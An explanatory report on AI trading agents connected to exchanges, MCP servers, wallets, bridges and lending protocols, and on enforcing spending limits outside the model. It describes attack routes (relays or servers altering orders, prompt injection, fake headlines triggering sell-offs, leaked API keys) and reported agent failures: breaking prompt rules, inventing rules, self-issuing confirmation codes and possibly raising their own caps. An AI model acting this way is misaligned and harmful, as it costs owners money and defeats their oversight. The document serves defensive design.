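# AI agents that trade through exchange APIs, bridges and lending protocols: tool access, third-party execution and accountability

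## How an AI agent's order reaches a market

An AI trading agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools. Its owner, the person or firm whose money it handles, gives it an instruction in ordinary language. The agent turns the instruction into orders at a venue, which may be an exchange, a broker or a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single company in charge). An ordinary trading bot follows rules that someone wrote in advance, but an agent has to work out what the owner meant and which requests will achieve it. It also depends on several other programs, most of them run by other companies, to get those requests to the venue.

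An AI agent usually connects to an exchange or broker through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Among crypto exchanges, Binance offers Agent OS, Coinbase offers Coinbase for Agents, Kraken has a command-line program and OKX has an agent trade kit. The brokers eToro, Public and Robinhood let customers connect their own agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood also began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026.

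Most figures on use come from the companies selling these products. The Block's *The Exchange as Agent Infrastructure*, a piece about Binance's Agent OS that uses Binance's own data, puts automated trades at 3.14% of the exchange's volume in the week ending October 19, 2026. Daily calls to Binance's MCP server passed one million in mid-October, about 8.8 times the level of a month earlier. Neither figure measures how much AI agents trade, because automated trades include those made by ordinary bots and a call can be just a price lookup. Roberts gives Robinhood's figures as over 150,000 customers with agent accounts and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is almost 200 transactions per customer, so Robinhood is probably counting much more than filled orders.

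### From a sentence to a filled order

Suppose the owner keeps $10,000 at an exchange and types "move 5% of my dollars into ether", the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent's app needs permission to use the account, which owners commonly give through an OAuth login or an API key. With an OAuth login, the owner signs in on the exchange's own page and approves a list of permissions. The exchange then issues the app a token, a credential that covers only those permissions and that the owner can cancel. The app never learns the password. An API is the interface through which programs use a service, and an API key is a secret string that the owner creates in the exchange's settings and copies into the agent's software. Keys also carry permissions. At Coinbase, for example, a key without the Trade permission can't place orders.

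Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), the app first requests a list of tools from the MCP server and passes it to the model with the owner's sentence. The model has no connection to the exchange and can only reply with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The app then sends that call to the server. Here the first call requests the account's balances.

Some owners place a model relay between the app and the model. The relay is a service that passes requests and replies along, often for a lower price than the model company charges. The app's connection to the relay and the relay's connection to the model company are encrypted separately. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the relay therefore holds the whole exchange in plain text, and that the agent can't tell whether a reply is the one the model produced.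 A dishonest operator could change a $500 order to $5,000, and an agent with no further check would send it. The exchange credential normally stays out of this traffic, because the app stores it and attaches it only to requests for the MCP server, but a key that someone pastes into the chat does pass through the relay.

It is harder to say how often relays misbehave. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays and found four that returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. The study confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses, but it used harmless, standalone requests, which might not trigger an attack aimed at a trading agent.

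The balance request now reaches the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Coinbase runs its own server, Kraken's is part of a program that the owner installs, and independent developers publish others. One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, but the server still receives the credential and whatever the model writes into a call. The server's operator can also alter the order on its way to the exchange, or the answer on its way back.

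Once the balance comes back, the model calculates that 5% is $500 and has to choose what to buy. "Dollars" might mean US dollars or a stablecoin such as USDC, a token designed to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. When Coinbase tested order placement, weaker models sometimes picked the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in USDC. "Into ether" is also ambiguous, because the same tools often let an agent buy a perpetual future, a contract with no end date whose value follows the price of an asset that the trader never owns. Traders usually put down only part of the position's value, so a modest fall in price can use up the deposit and lead the venue to close the position by force (liquidation). Kraken offers agents 151 commands through its MCP server, and its program covers 317 perpetual contracts alongside ordinary purchases.

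Suppose the model chooses correctly and returns a second call, an order to buy ether with 500 USDC. The exchange checks the credential, its permissions and any limits the owner has set, then matches the order with sellers. A market order fills at once at the best available price, while a limit order fills only at a stated price or better and may never fill. Slippage is the difference between the price expected when the order was sent and the price at which it fills. Coinbase estimates an order's value when it arrives and leaves out fees, so a market order can cost more than the estimate. An agent can avoid this on a purchase by stating how much to spend instead of how much ether to buy.

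The exchange has a full record of the account and the order, but not of how the agent decided on the order. Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* quotes Jeff Li, Binance's vice president of product: "We really cannot see the reasoning." If the agent misreads an instruction, the exchange still receives a valid order.

After the model receives notice of the fill, it writes the owner a short confirmation. That message also passes through the relay, so the exchange's own app is a more reliable place than the chat for the owner to check what happened.

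### Adding a wallet, a bridge and a lending protocol

Now the owner asks the agent to "take that ether to another blockchain and borrow $200 against it". The agent may get stuck at the first step, because the ether has to leave the exchange. Coinbase gives agents no tool for withdrawals, and The Block reports that Binance does not let agents make external withdrawals either. On either exchange, the owner makes the transfer by hand.

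The ether goes to a wallet, software that manages a private key. The key is a secret number used to sign transactions, and the blockchain's computers accept any transaction with a valid signature. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money, much as with cash. An agent may hold the key itself or ask a wallet service to sign. Coinbase's Base MCP takes the second approach. It connects AI apps to a wallet on Base, a blockchain network, for trading and lending, according to *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (Roberts, 2026). The owner links an agent by approving the connection in the wallet account, according to Base's setup guide.

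From here on the agent deals with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. It signs a transaction that sends the ether to a bridge, a system that releases or creates assets on one blockchain after checking a message from another. The owner can't use the ether on either blockchain until the transfer completes, so the agent must wait and confirm that it arrived. The agent may receive a token that represents ether and can lose its value if the bridge fails. It also needs some of the second blockchain's own currency to pay fees there.

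Finally, the agent uses the lending protocol, a set of smart contracts that lend assets against collateral. It deposits the ether, then signs another transaction to borrow $200 in stablecoins. If the price of ether later drops far enough, the protocol lets others repay the debt and take the collateral, whether or not the agent is running. No employee reads the order before it takes effect, so a deposit to the wrong contract, or a loan of $2,000 where the owner wanted $200, goes through if it meets the contract's rules.

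| Hop | Who runs it | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's app | The owner or an AI company | The conversation, tool results and stored credentials | Every request it sends |
| Model relay | A third party, if the owner uses one | Requests and replies in plain text | Both |
| Model | The model company | The same text | The choice of tool and its inputs |
| MCP server | The venue, a developer or the owner | Calls and the credentials attached to them | The order it forwards and the result it returns |
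| Exchange | The exchange company | The account, orders and fills | Whether it accepts the order; access to the account |
| Wallet | The owner or a wallet company | Each transaction that needs a signature | What it signs, if it controls the key |
| Bridge | Its developers and whoever checks its messages | Transfers, which are usually public | Whether and when assets appear on the other side |
| Lending protocol | Smart contracts, and whoever may alter their settings | Deposits and loans, usually public | Lending terms, within the powers the contracts grant |

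### What the owner can undo

The owner or the agent can cancel a limit order until it fills. After that, the trade normally stands. The owner can resell the ether, but at the new price and with a second fee. Moving money between two of the owner's portfolios at an exchange is easy to reverse.

Algithami contrasts blockchain transactions, which no one can reverse once the network has finalized them, with ordinary web requests, where an error usually means wrong information and a repeat does little harm. The owner can return bridged ether only by making another transfer, and can recover collateral only after repaying enough of the loan. Liquidations can't be reversed, and neither can the small payments that agents make for market data through x402, a protocol for paying per web request, usually in stablecoins. If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether it has already paid.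 Coinbase tells agents to label each payment with a unique code and to reuse that code on a retry, since a new one can tie up the money twice.

An exchange can cancel a token or an API key within moments, though this doesn't undo earlier trades. No one can cancel a private key, so if it leaks, the owner has to move the assets to a new key before the thief takes them.

### Four levels of autonomy

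How many of these steps happen without a person depends on the setup. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents that handle money, distinguish four levels. Applied to the ether purchase, they look like this:

- **Level 0, advisory.** The agent works out that 5% is $500, and the owner places the order.
- **Level 1, supervised.** The agent places orders of a type that the owner has approved in advance, within strict limits, and asks about exceptions.
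- **Level 2, delegated.** The agent decides for itself when to buy and sell within a written policy, and the owner reviews the results from time to time.
- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The owner sets a goal and some constraints, and the agent manages the whole portfolio with no one overseeing individual trades.

In a very common arrangement that falls between the first two, the owner approves every order. *SoK* calls such tools "co-pilot systems" and excludes them from its definition of an autonomous agent. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents, uses a finer scale from A0 to A4, with a separate grade, A2, for approval of every order. It puts the broker Webull's MCP server at A4 because the order tools check only that a request is well formed before placing the order.

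The level of approval an order needs can vary even on the same exchange. Coinbase's ChatGPT plugin, launched in November 2026, holds every order until the owner approves it on a Coinbase confirmation card, while the company's older custom connection to ChatGPT had no such step, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches trading plugin for ChatGPT*. Over Coinbase's general MCP connection, Coinbase found that Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. A confirmation request in the chat is weaker protection than the card because the model can skip it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends keeping a person in the loop for tool calls but doesn't require any particular form of approval. Anyone assessing a setup therefore has to find out which program enforces the approval and whether the agent can bypass it.

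### Why securing one hop is not enough

Mao and colleagues call the security of these agents a cross-layer problem. They divide an agent system into layers such as reasoning, tools, asset custody and settlement, then check each pair for ways a failure in one layer could get past the other's defenses and cause harm there. They find 12 such routes.

A faulty or hostile tool might report a false price, so that the model reasons well from bad data and buys ether at the wrong moment. A tool might also change the amount of the order after the model has decided correctly. In both cases, the exchange would receive a valid login and a well-formed order. Comparing prices from several sources helps with the first problem but not the second, which requires checking that the order sent matches the one the agent chose.

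The 12 routes come from a review of papers, protocol documents and incident reports, so they show how harm could occur but not how often it does. *SoK* marks several as speculative. It ranks four as the most immediate: the two above, outside text that triggers a transaction (prompt injection), and tampered add-ons. It largely excludes transfers between blockchains, so the 12 routes barely cover the risks that the bridge in the second instruction adds.

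## Writing limits for the agent and enforcing them on every order

An owner who doesn't approve each order needs limits that hold even when the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The owner has to write a policy precise enough for a program to apply, then run that program on every order before it reaches the exchange.

### Why a sentence in the prompt is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write a rule into its instructions, such as "never put more than 10% of the account in one asset". The model reads the rule with the rest of its prompt before writing an order. If it overlooks the rule or gets the arithmetic wrong, the order still goes out.

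*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break the rules in their prompts. Five models traded crypto and US stocks for about 30 days in April and May 2026, with live prices and simulated money. One version of each agent had a list of hard rules in its prompt, including a ban on leverage above 5 times, and had to explain which rules it had checked. A separate program then checked its decisions. The pass rate on the hard rules ranged from 0.613 for Qwen3-Max to 0.888 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Many breaches of the cap on a single asset happened because the agent incorrectly combined its existing holding, the new order and recent price changes. Newer models may do better, but at a pass rate of 0.99, an agent that makes 100 decisions a week would still break a rule about once a week. Agents with similar profits can also differ widely in how often they follow the rules. GPT-5.4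 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned between 5.7% and 5.8%, but their pass rates were 0.682 and 0.877.

The wording of a prompt can also change behavior in ways its writer didn't intend. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describe DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their owners' ether. In tests before launch, 57% of sell decisions cited trading rules the model had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". The developers reduced this to 3%, partly by removing legal-sounding language. When they moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%.

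Asking the model to work out the risk of liquidation first doesn't seem to help. The same laboratory later ran a fleet of agents that traded perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), agents that stated how far the price was from liquidation chose the same position sizes as agents that didn't. The agents that stated the distance also had their positions liquidated more often (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because agents tended to state it when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

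Like a prompt, a settings screen can mislead people about which limits are enforced. In DX Terminal Pro, the trade-size slider only guided the model, while the software behind it rejected any order above a separate maximum size or slippage tolerance. In the later fleet, an owner's written strategy could override the trading-frequency slider. Anyone judging a setup has to check what happens to an order that exceeds each setting.

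*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* usefully defines a real limit as a control outside the model that applies to every order and that the agent cannot clear. A cap on size or losses and a mandatory human confirmation both qualify. One options-trading system in the study requires a confirmation code for each order, but the agent creates and redeems the code itself, so the code provides no protection.

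Published designs offer few limits to copy. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, audited the code of seven academic trading agents and found that none had a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The agents also lack code for sending orders, so whoever connects one to an exchange has to add both that code and the limits.

### A policy in four parts

Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose a format for the written policy. They don't treat the owner's ordinary-language request as the record of what the owner authorized. Instead the owner fills in four lists, which together define the permitted actions at time *t*:

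$$S_t = (T_t, R_t, M_t, U_t)$$

The right-hand column below shows what an owner might write for the $10,000 account that buys ether.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *T*: allowed tools and venues | Actions, tools, exchanges, products and accounts | Buy, sell and cancel; ether and bitcoin priced in USDC; one named account |
| *R*: risk budgets | Caps on leverage, size, order rate, slippage, holding time and number of positions | $500 per order; $2,000 in ether overall; 10 orders an hour; 0.3% slippage |
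| *M*: market-state rules | Tighter caps when volatility, liquidity or funding is extreme | Halve the dollar caps when ether is twice as volatile as usual |
| *U*: account-state rules | Tighter caps when the account is in trouble | After a 10% fall from the account's peak, accept only orders that reduce a position |

Funding, in the third row, is the regular payment that one side of a perpetual contract makes to the other.

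An action is in scope if it satisfies all four parts. It is out of scope if it exceeds a cap, uses a tool, venue or product that isn't on the list, or isn't allowed in the current state of the market or account. A program can test each of these without interpreting anyone's words. An order for $500 passes and an order for $5,000 fails, no matter how the model interprets "move 5% of my dollars into ether". A perpetual future on ether also fails, because the list contains only ordinary purchases.

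The caps have to cover totals as well as single orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for testing pre-trade checks, describes a check that rejects an order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10 units each at the same price. A stricter check in the paper adds the new order to the account's open orders on the same side. Related assets need a shared cap too. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that caps the money at stake across all contracts about the same event. The owner of a crypto-trading agent might likewise put ether, tokens that represent ether and futures on ether under one cap.

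Some prototypes use a language model to turn a written policy into executable rules. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that this makes the enforcement layer, which is meant to behave the same way every time, less predictable. A model can draft the rules, but the owner should check the numbers and then lock them. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the policy. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent's role in the smart contract let it submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change settings or rewrite the owner's strategy.

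### Measuring the delegation gap

Almost every agent is able to do more than its owner meant to authorize. Borjigin and colleagues call the expected loss from those extra actions the delegation gap:

$$DG = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a_t)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a_t \notin A_{\text{intended}}(S_t)\}\right]$$

Here *a* is an action, *ℓ* is the loss it causes, and *A* is the set of actions the policy permits. The term in bold equals 1 when the action is outside *A* and 0 otherwise, so losses from permitted actions don't count. The average covers everything the deployed system might do, including after an attack.

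Nobody can observe that average directly, so the paper estimates it from a log of *N* actions. One estimator is the share of actions that were out of scope, and the other is their share of the losses:

$$\widehat{DG}_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_t \notin A_{\text{intended}}(S_t)\}$$

$$\widehat{DG}_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell(a_t)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{a_t \notin A_{\text{intended}}(S_t)\}}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}|\ell(a_t)|+\epsilon}$$

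The *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a log contains 10 actions, 2 of them out of scope. One bought an unlisted token and lost $250, and the other was an oversized ether order that lost $150. If the absolute losses on all 10 actions total $1,000, the rate is 2/10 = 0.2 and the loss share is $400/$1,000 = 0.4.

The second formula's denominator uses absolute values but its numerator keeps the sign, so a profitable breach offsets a losing one. If the oversized order had made $150, the loss share would drop to $100/$1,000 = 0.1, even though the agent had broken the same rules. The rate would still be 0.2, so an owner should look at both measures.

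Both figures also depend on the policy. An owner who permits 50 times leverage will record a small gap and may still lose everything. In the paper, the log can hold attempted or executed actions. Counting them separately is useful because attempts show how often the model or an attacker tries something forbidden, while executions show how often the checks fail.

### Checking an order before it leaves

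Borjigin and colleagues apply the same policy through a checking layer called Survivability-Aware Execution, which sits between the agent and the exchange and treats every order as untrusted. The agent submits a request that lists the product, venue, side, size, leverage, order type and maximum acceptable slippage.

The layer combines the request with a context, which it gathers itself. The context includes the account's value, open positions and recent losses, along with the market's volatility, funding and liquidity. It also includes a trust state, which scores the origin and the powers of the skill behind the request (a skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that teaches an agent a task). A separate flag records whether a monitor has detected prompt injection. The layer then adjusts the owner's default budgets:

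$$B_t = B_0 \cdot g(\text{market}) \cdot h(\text{account}) \cdot q(\text{trust})$$

A factor below 1 reduces the budget. The market and account factors come from figures the owner can verify. The trust factor depends on scores that may be wrong or outdated, as the paper acknowledges.

Finally the layer returns a decision: allow, limit or block. "Limit" means that it changes the request to the nearest order the budgets permit. For leverage, the ratio of a position's size to the money the trader has put down, that means taking the smaller of two numbers. The default caps are 3 in a calm market, 2 in a volatile one and 1 in an extreme one. A request for 10 times leverage in a volatile market therefore becomes

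$$L_{\text{effective}} = \min(L_{\text{requested}}, L_{\text{cap}}) = \min(10, 2) = 2$$

The agent puts down $1,000 and asks for a $10,000 position, but gets one of $2,000. A 5% fall in price would then cost $100 instead of $500.

The layer can also split a large order into slices and impose a wait between orders, by default 60 seconds in a volatile market and 120 in an extreme one. It logs the rule that applied, the budgets and the order it finally sent. The agent needs to read that result, because if it assumes the original order went through, it will plan around a position it doesn't have or send the remainder again.

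Waiting periods can stop an agent from closing a losing position. Under the published procedure, an order that breaks a waiting period results in no action, and there is no stated exception for closing a position. An owner should add that exception, because a blocked exit in a falling market can cost more than a blocked purchase. By comparison, Nandi and colleagues always let the account cancel orders.

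The layer can enforce limits only if the agent can't bypass it, so the layer should hold the exchange credential and the agent should have no copy. Borjigin and colleagues also distribute their layer as a skill, but an agent that has both the skill and a working exchange key can still send orders directly to the exchange. Some exchanges and wallets can also enforce limits themselves, which protects the owner if the layer fails.

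A second language model is a poor substitute for these checks when prices move fast. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the full layer added about 0.01 milliseconds to each decision. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-based risk managers review each trade, took more than four minutes per decision.

### How much one step can lose

Borjigin and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss in a single time step. If *e* is the exposure that an order creates and the layer keeps it within a budget *B*, then

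$$\ell(e_t) - \ell(0) \le K\lVert e_t\rVert \le K B_t$$

The left side is the extra loss compared with holding no position. *K* is the most the loss can grow per extra unit of exposure. For a $2,000 position in a market that can't fall more than 5% in one step, *K* is 0.05 and the bound is $100.

The proof assumes that such a *K* exists, meaning that the loss is Lipschitz. The policy controls *B*, but *K* depends on the market and is not known in advance. If ether falls 20% before the agent can act, the same position loses $400. The bound excludes liquidation, which can make the loss jump, and the paper covers that case only by simulation.

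The bound also covers only one step, so an agent can lose $100 ten times in a row and use up a $1,000 deposit without ever exceeding the bound. A policy therefore also needs a limit on accumulated losses. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stops opening positions once its drawdown passes a threshold. Drawdown is the fall from the account's highest value as a share of that value, so an account that peaked at $10,000 and now holds $9,000 has a drawdown of 0.1. The agent also has caps on each trade, each event and its total exposure, and it closes any position that loses more than a fixed share of its cost. All five checks run outside the prompt.

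### The Binance replay

Borjigin and colleagues tested their layer on Binance prices for bitcoin and ether perpetual futures from September 1 to December 1, 2025, replayed in 15-minute steps. They mixed forbidden actions into a trading strategy's normal orders. These attacks included excessive leverage, floods of orders, unauthorized tools and venues, and risky trades in extreme markets.

| Setup | Maximum drawdown | Out-of-scope rate | Loss share | Attack success | Legitimate requests blocked |
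|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.4643 | 0.059 | 0.647 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fixed limits | 0.1184 | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.885 | 1.1% |
| Budgets that tighten with market and account | 0.0325 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.760 | 0 |
| The same, with waiting periods | 0.0363 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.759 | 0 |
| Full layer, with trust scores | 0.0319 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.728 | 0 |

The paper's headline result compares the last row with the first. Maximum drawdown falls from 46% to 3%, and the share of losses from out-of-scope actions falls from 65% to 2%. But the first row is a weak baseline, even if many bots do run that way. Ordinary fixed limits (a leverage cap, a position cap, a stop-loss and a rate limit) achieve about 80% of the reduction in drawdown on their own. Tightening the budgets in bad conditions achieves most of the remaining reduction, and the trust scores, the part designed specifically for agents,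 hardly change the losses.

Attacks still succeed 73% of the time, even though the losses nearly vanish. The out-of-scope rate helps explain this, since it falls by only about a fifth. Many forbidden actions apparently still went through, but at a much smaller size. The paper also defines attack success in more than one way. Under one definition, an attack succeeds if the layer doesn't block it, so an order cut from 10 times leverage to 2 counts as a success. Under another, an attack succeeds only if the order that reaches the exchange breaks the policy, so the same trimmed order would count as a failure. According to the paper, the remaining successes are mostly attempts near the boundary between market states, or requests that are formally in scope but harmful, and the layer tends to limit ambiguous orders instead of blocking them. That explanation fits the first definition better.

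The tuning also aimed to minimize drawdown, extreme losses, the loss share and delay, and only required attack success to be no higher than 0.80. A stricter layer might have stopped more attacks, but it would probably have refused some legitimate orders.

"No legitimate request blocked" means only that the layer refused no legitimate request outright. A legitimate order that the layer cut to a fifth of its size wouldn't be counted as blocked, although the owner could miss most of a profitable trade. The paper mentions a stricter definition that would include heavily reduced orders but reports no separate result for it.

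The paper names no language model in the replay, so the results don't show that the layer protects one from being fooled. The trading strategy has settings such as thresholds and look-back periods, and a program generated the attacks. This is a fair way to test a checking layer, which should work whatever produces the orders. But the replay doesn't measure how often a real agent would produce orders like those in the test, and the improvement depends on the number and size of the injected attacks.

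There are other reasons for caution. The layer's designers, who work at the trading company True Trading and at Inc4.net, tested it themselves on two assets over three months. The strategy lost money on average with and without the layer, so any rule that made it trade less would have reduced the losses. The paper doesn't compare the layer with trading smaller amounts. No position was liquidated in any setup, even with no checks, so the replay didn't test the layer against liquidation, the greatest danger of leverage.

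The paper's return and drawdown figures for the full layer are also hard to reconcile. It estimates an average return of between −0.0023% and −0.0017% per step, which would compound to a loss of 14% to 18% over roughly 8,700 steps, but it reports a maximum drawdown of only 3.2%. The same calculation for the setup without checks is consistent with its reported drawdown. The exact size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, though it's plausible that capping leverage and position size prevents large losses.

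### Tests with language models, and what tighter limits cost

Wang and Saxena tested hard limits using decisions from real models. Three models each sold an entire stock position after reading one fake headline. The researchers then simulated a market with agents that made the same decisions, and with 400 agents the headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate experiment without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model removed both effects. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs.

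*TradeGauntlet* also measures the drawbacks of such checks. Nandi and colleagues, four independent researchers, had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 trade in 1,680 short simulated sessions. The models either bought a fixed quantity or acted as market makers, which post offers to buy and sell at the same time. The study's rules concern fair market conduct more than the owner's losses, but the checks work in much the same way as an owner's caps.

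Without checks, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, because a new order matched one it had already posted. Exchanges and regulators may treat such trades as manipulation. A one-sentence reminder in the prompt cut this to 2 of 30 sessions, and the pre-trade checks cut it to zero. The checks also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. A rule against posting orders at more than two price levels caused 63 of Sonnet's 89 rejections, and the cap on total size caused only 9, so an owner who saw only the lost trades might have loosened the wrong limit.

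The effect of a cap depends on how tight it is and who is trading. In further tests with scripted traders, a cap of twice the quantity usually available at the best price had almost no effect on two programs that were working through a large order in pieces. With the cap halved, those programs filled 20 and 8 percentage points less of their orders. Large market makers could hardly trade under the tighter cap, while small ones were unaffected.

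Tighter caps restrained an adversary more, but not completely. The adversary was a search program that looked for ways to profit from misleading orders without triggering an alert. The looser cap cut its best gains by between 0% and 44%, depending on how the researchers assumed prices react to posted orders. Borjigin and colleagues say their own replay didn't cover adaptive attackers like this one.

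A sensible way to choose limits is to run a draft policy against past or simulated orders and review every rejection. If the owner would have approved most of the orders that a cap rejected, that cap is too tight. The harm from a wrong rejection also depends on the trader. Someone who buys ether once a month loses little, whereas a market maker may be left with a position it can't balance.

### Bad trades that pass every check

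A policy can restrict the size and type of a trade, but it can't ensure that the trade is a good idea. If the agent spends $500 on ether just before a 20% fall, every check passes and the owner loses $100. An attacker who knows the limits can try to cause the same kind of loss by persuading the agent to buy a permitted amount of a permitted token. Neither loss would appear in the delegation gap.

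Agents have made expensive mistakes without an attacker. DX Terminal Pro regularly removed a token from the game and compensated its holders. When the price of one such token collapsed in a test, the agents failed to account for the coming compensation and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Barton and colleagues fixed this by explaining the payout in the prompt before the model received the falling price. A size limit could have slowed the selling but not corrected the agents' error.

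In the laboratory's later fleet, 205 of 6,400 closed positions ended in liquidation, accounting for 74% of gross losses. Barton and colleagues traced 62% of the liquidations to one combination of settings, a momentum strategy at the highest trading frequency, which made up about 11% of positions. The agents mostly used leverage that their settings encouraged. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, but the liquidation rate rose from 0.7% for the sixth of positions in the calmest markets to 4.3% for the sixth in the most volatile.

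Market-state rules should help most here. Barton and colleagues recommend that the trading tool itself reduce leverage when volatility rises, although they hadn't yet tested that change. They did test automatic exits, which close a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. On the same set of positions, these exits improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing the worst losses. The fleet would still have lost money under every exit rule they tried.

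An agent can also follow its rules and still lose money. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, report on four agents run by their own company, Hygentra. Over six months the agents closed 2,627 positions, 82% of them simulated, and 97.5% of gross losses stayed within the stop-loss levels the agents had declared in advance. The busiest agent still lost an average of 0.043% per trade after fees.

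### Making sure the limits still work

Limits can stop working without anyone noticing. At Hygentra, a configuration flag switched off the engine's stop-loss and profit-taking orders from August 13 to 25, 2026. In the fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, over one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without protective exit orders. They recommend opening the position and placing its protection in a single request, so neither can happen without the other.

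An absence of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Nandi and colleagues prove this for a simple case. If a check stops orders above twice the normal market quantity, an alarm set at three times the normal quantity can never go off. The lack of alerts is then a result of the strict check, and is not evidence that the alarm works or that the agent behaves well. Success rates can mislead in a similar way. DX Terminal Pro reports that 99.9% of transactions settled, but that figure excludes orders the software had already rejected.

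Before funding an agent, the owner can test the policy with a few orders it should refuse, such as one above the size cap and one for an unlisted product, and repeat the test after every software change. The log should record the requested order, the decision and its reason, the order actually sent and the policy version in force. With those records, the owner can tell an agent that stays within its limits from one that repeatedly requests orders that exceed them.

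## Connecting the agent to an exchange or brokerage account

An owner's own checks protect an account only if the agent can't bypass them to reach the venue. When connecting the agent, the owner therefore has to choose how it logs in, what it may do, which money it can use and whether a person approves each order.

Venues change these settings often. When Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents on June 11, 2026, it offered separate portfolios and promised spending limits "soon". Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, reported the limits on November 12. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, connected agents to funded accounts at seven brokers and found that all seven changed their offerings between July 31 and November 2. Reviews can be out of date within months, so anyone judging a setup needs the venue's current documentation.

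### API key or OAuth login

Coinbase accepts OAuth logins only from apps on its own list, which includes ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Codex. Other agents use Coinbase's command-line program with an API key.

The owner picks the app's permissions and portfolios on the OAuth approval screen, which deserves a careful look. Coinbase tells agents to request every permission their intended work needs, even though the first connection test only reads a list of portfolios. The app can also receive a refresh token, which lets it renew its access without another login, so it can stay connected after the conversation ends.

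An API key is easier to steal, since the owner downloads it as a file and the agent's software has to keep a copy. On Linux, that copy may be in plain text unless the owner installs extra software. Coinbase recommends setting an allowlist of the internet addresses from which it will accept the key. This prevents a thief from using a copied key on another network, but it doesn't stop someone who controls the owner's computer. The setup steps also include a checkbox that allows requests from any address, which owners in a hurry will probably select.

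It is worse to let an agent that controls a web browser use the account while the owner is logged in. Interactive Brokers warns in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* that linking such an agent gives it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". At Coinbase, a browser agent might be able to open the settings page and raise its own caps.

### The 3Commas key leak

Trading bots had problems with leaked API keys before AI agents did. 3Commas, a service that ran bots for its customers, stored the API keys to their exchange accounts. In late 2022, some customers reported unauthorized trades at Binance, KuCoin and Coinbase, according to ForkLog. On December 11, 3Commas blamed "false rumors". It confirmed the leak on December 28, the same day Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he was "reasonably sure" that keys had leaked widely, according to The Block's *Binance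 warns about 3Commas API leak, says users should disable keys* (2022).

A group of traders put their losses at about $22 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). SiliconANGLE describes 100,000 published API keys, while ForkLog reports that the attackers had about 100,000 and published 10,000.

*AI Trading Agents*, a risk guide from the exchange Bitfinex, adds that many of the keys had more permissions than the bots needed. Allowlists could have stopped thieves from using the keys on their own computers. The 17 days between the denial and the confirmation are also a good reason to replace a key at the first unexplained trade instead of waiting for the company that stored it to admit a leak.

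### Read or trade permission

An agent that only gives advice needs only read permission, which lets it look up balances, orders and prices but not place orders. The owner still gives up some privacy. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms.

Inskip recommends starting with read-only access and comparing the balances the agent reports with those in the broker's app. Webull's local server, which runs on the user's own computer, starts in a test environment, and users can turn off its trading tools in a configuration file. The broker tastytrade also has a read-only setting, but its *MCP Server* warns that the server connects by default to real accounts, where every order moves real money.

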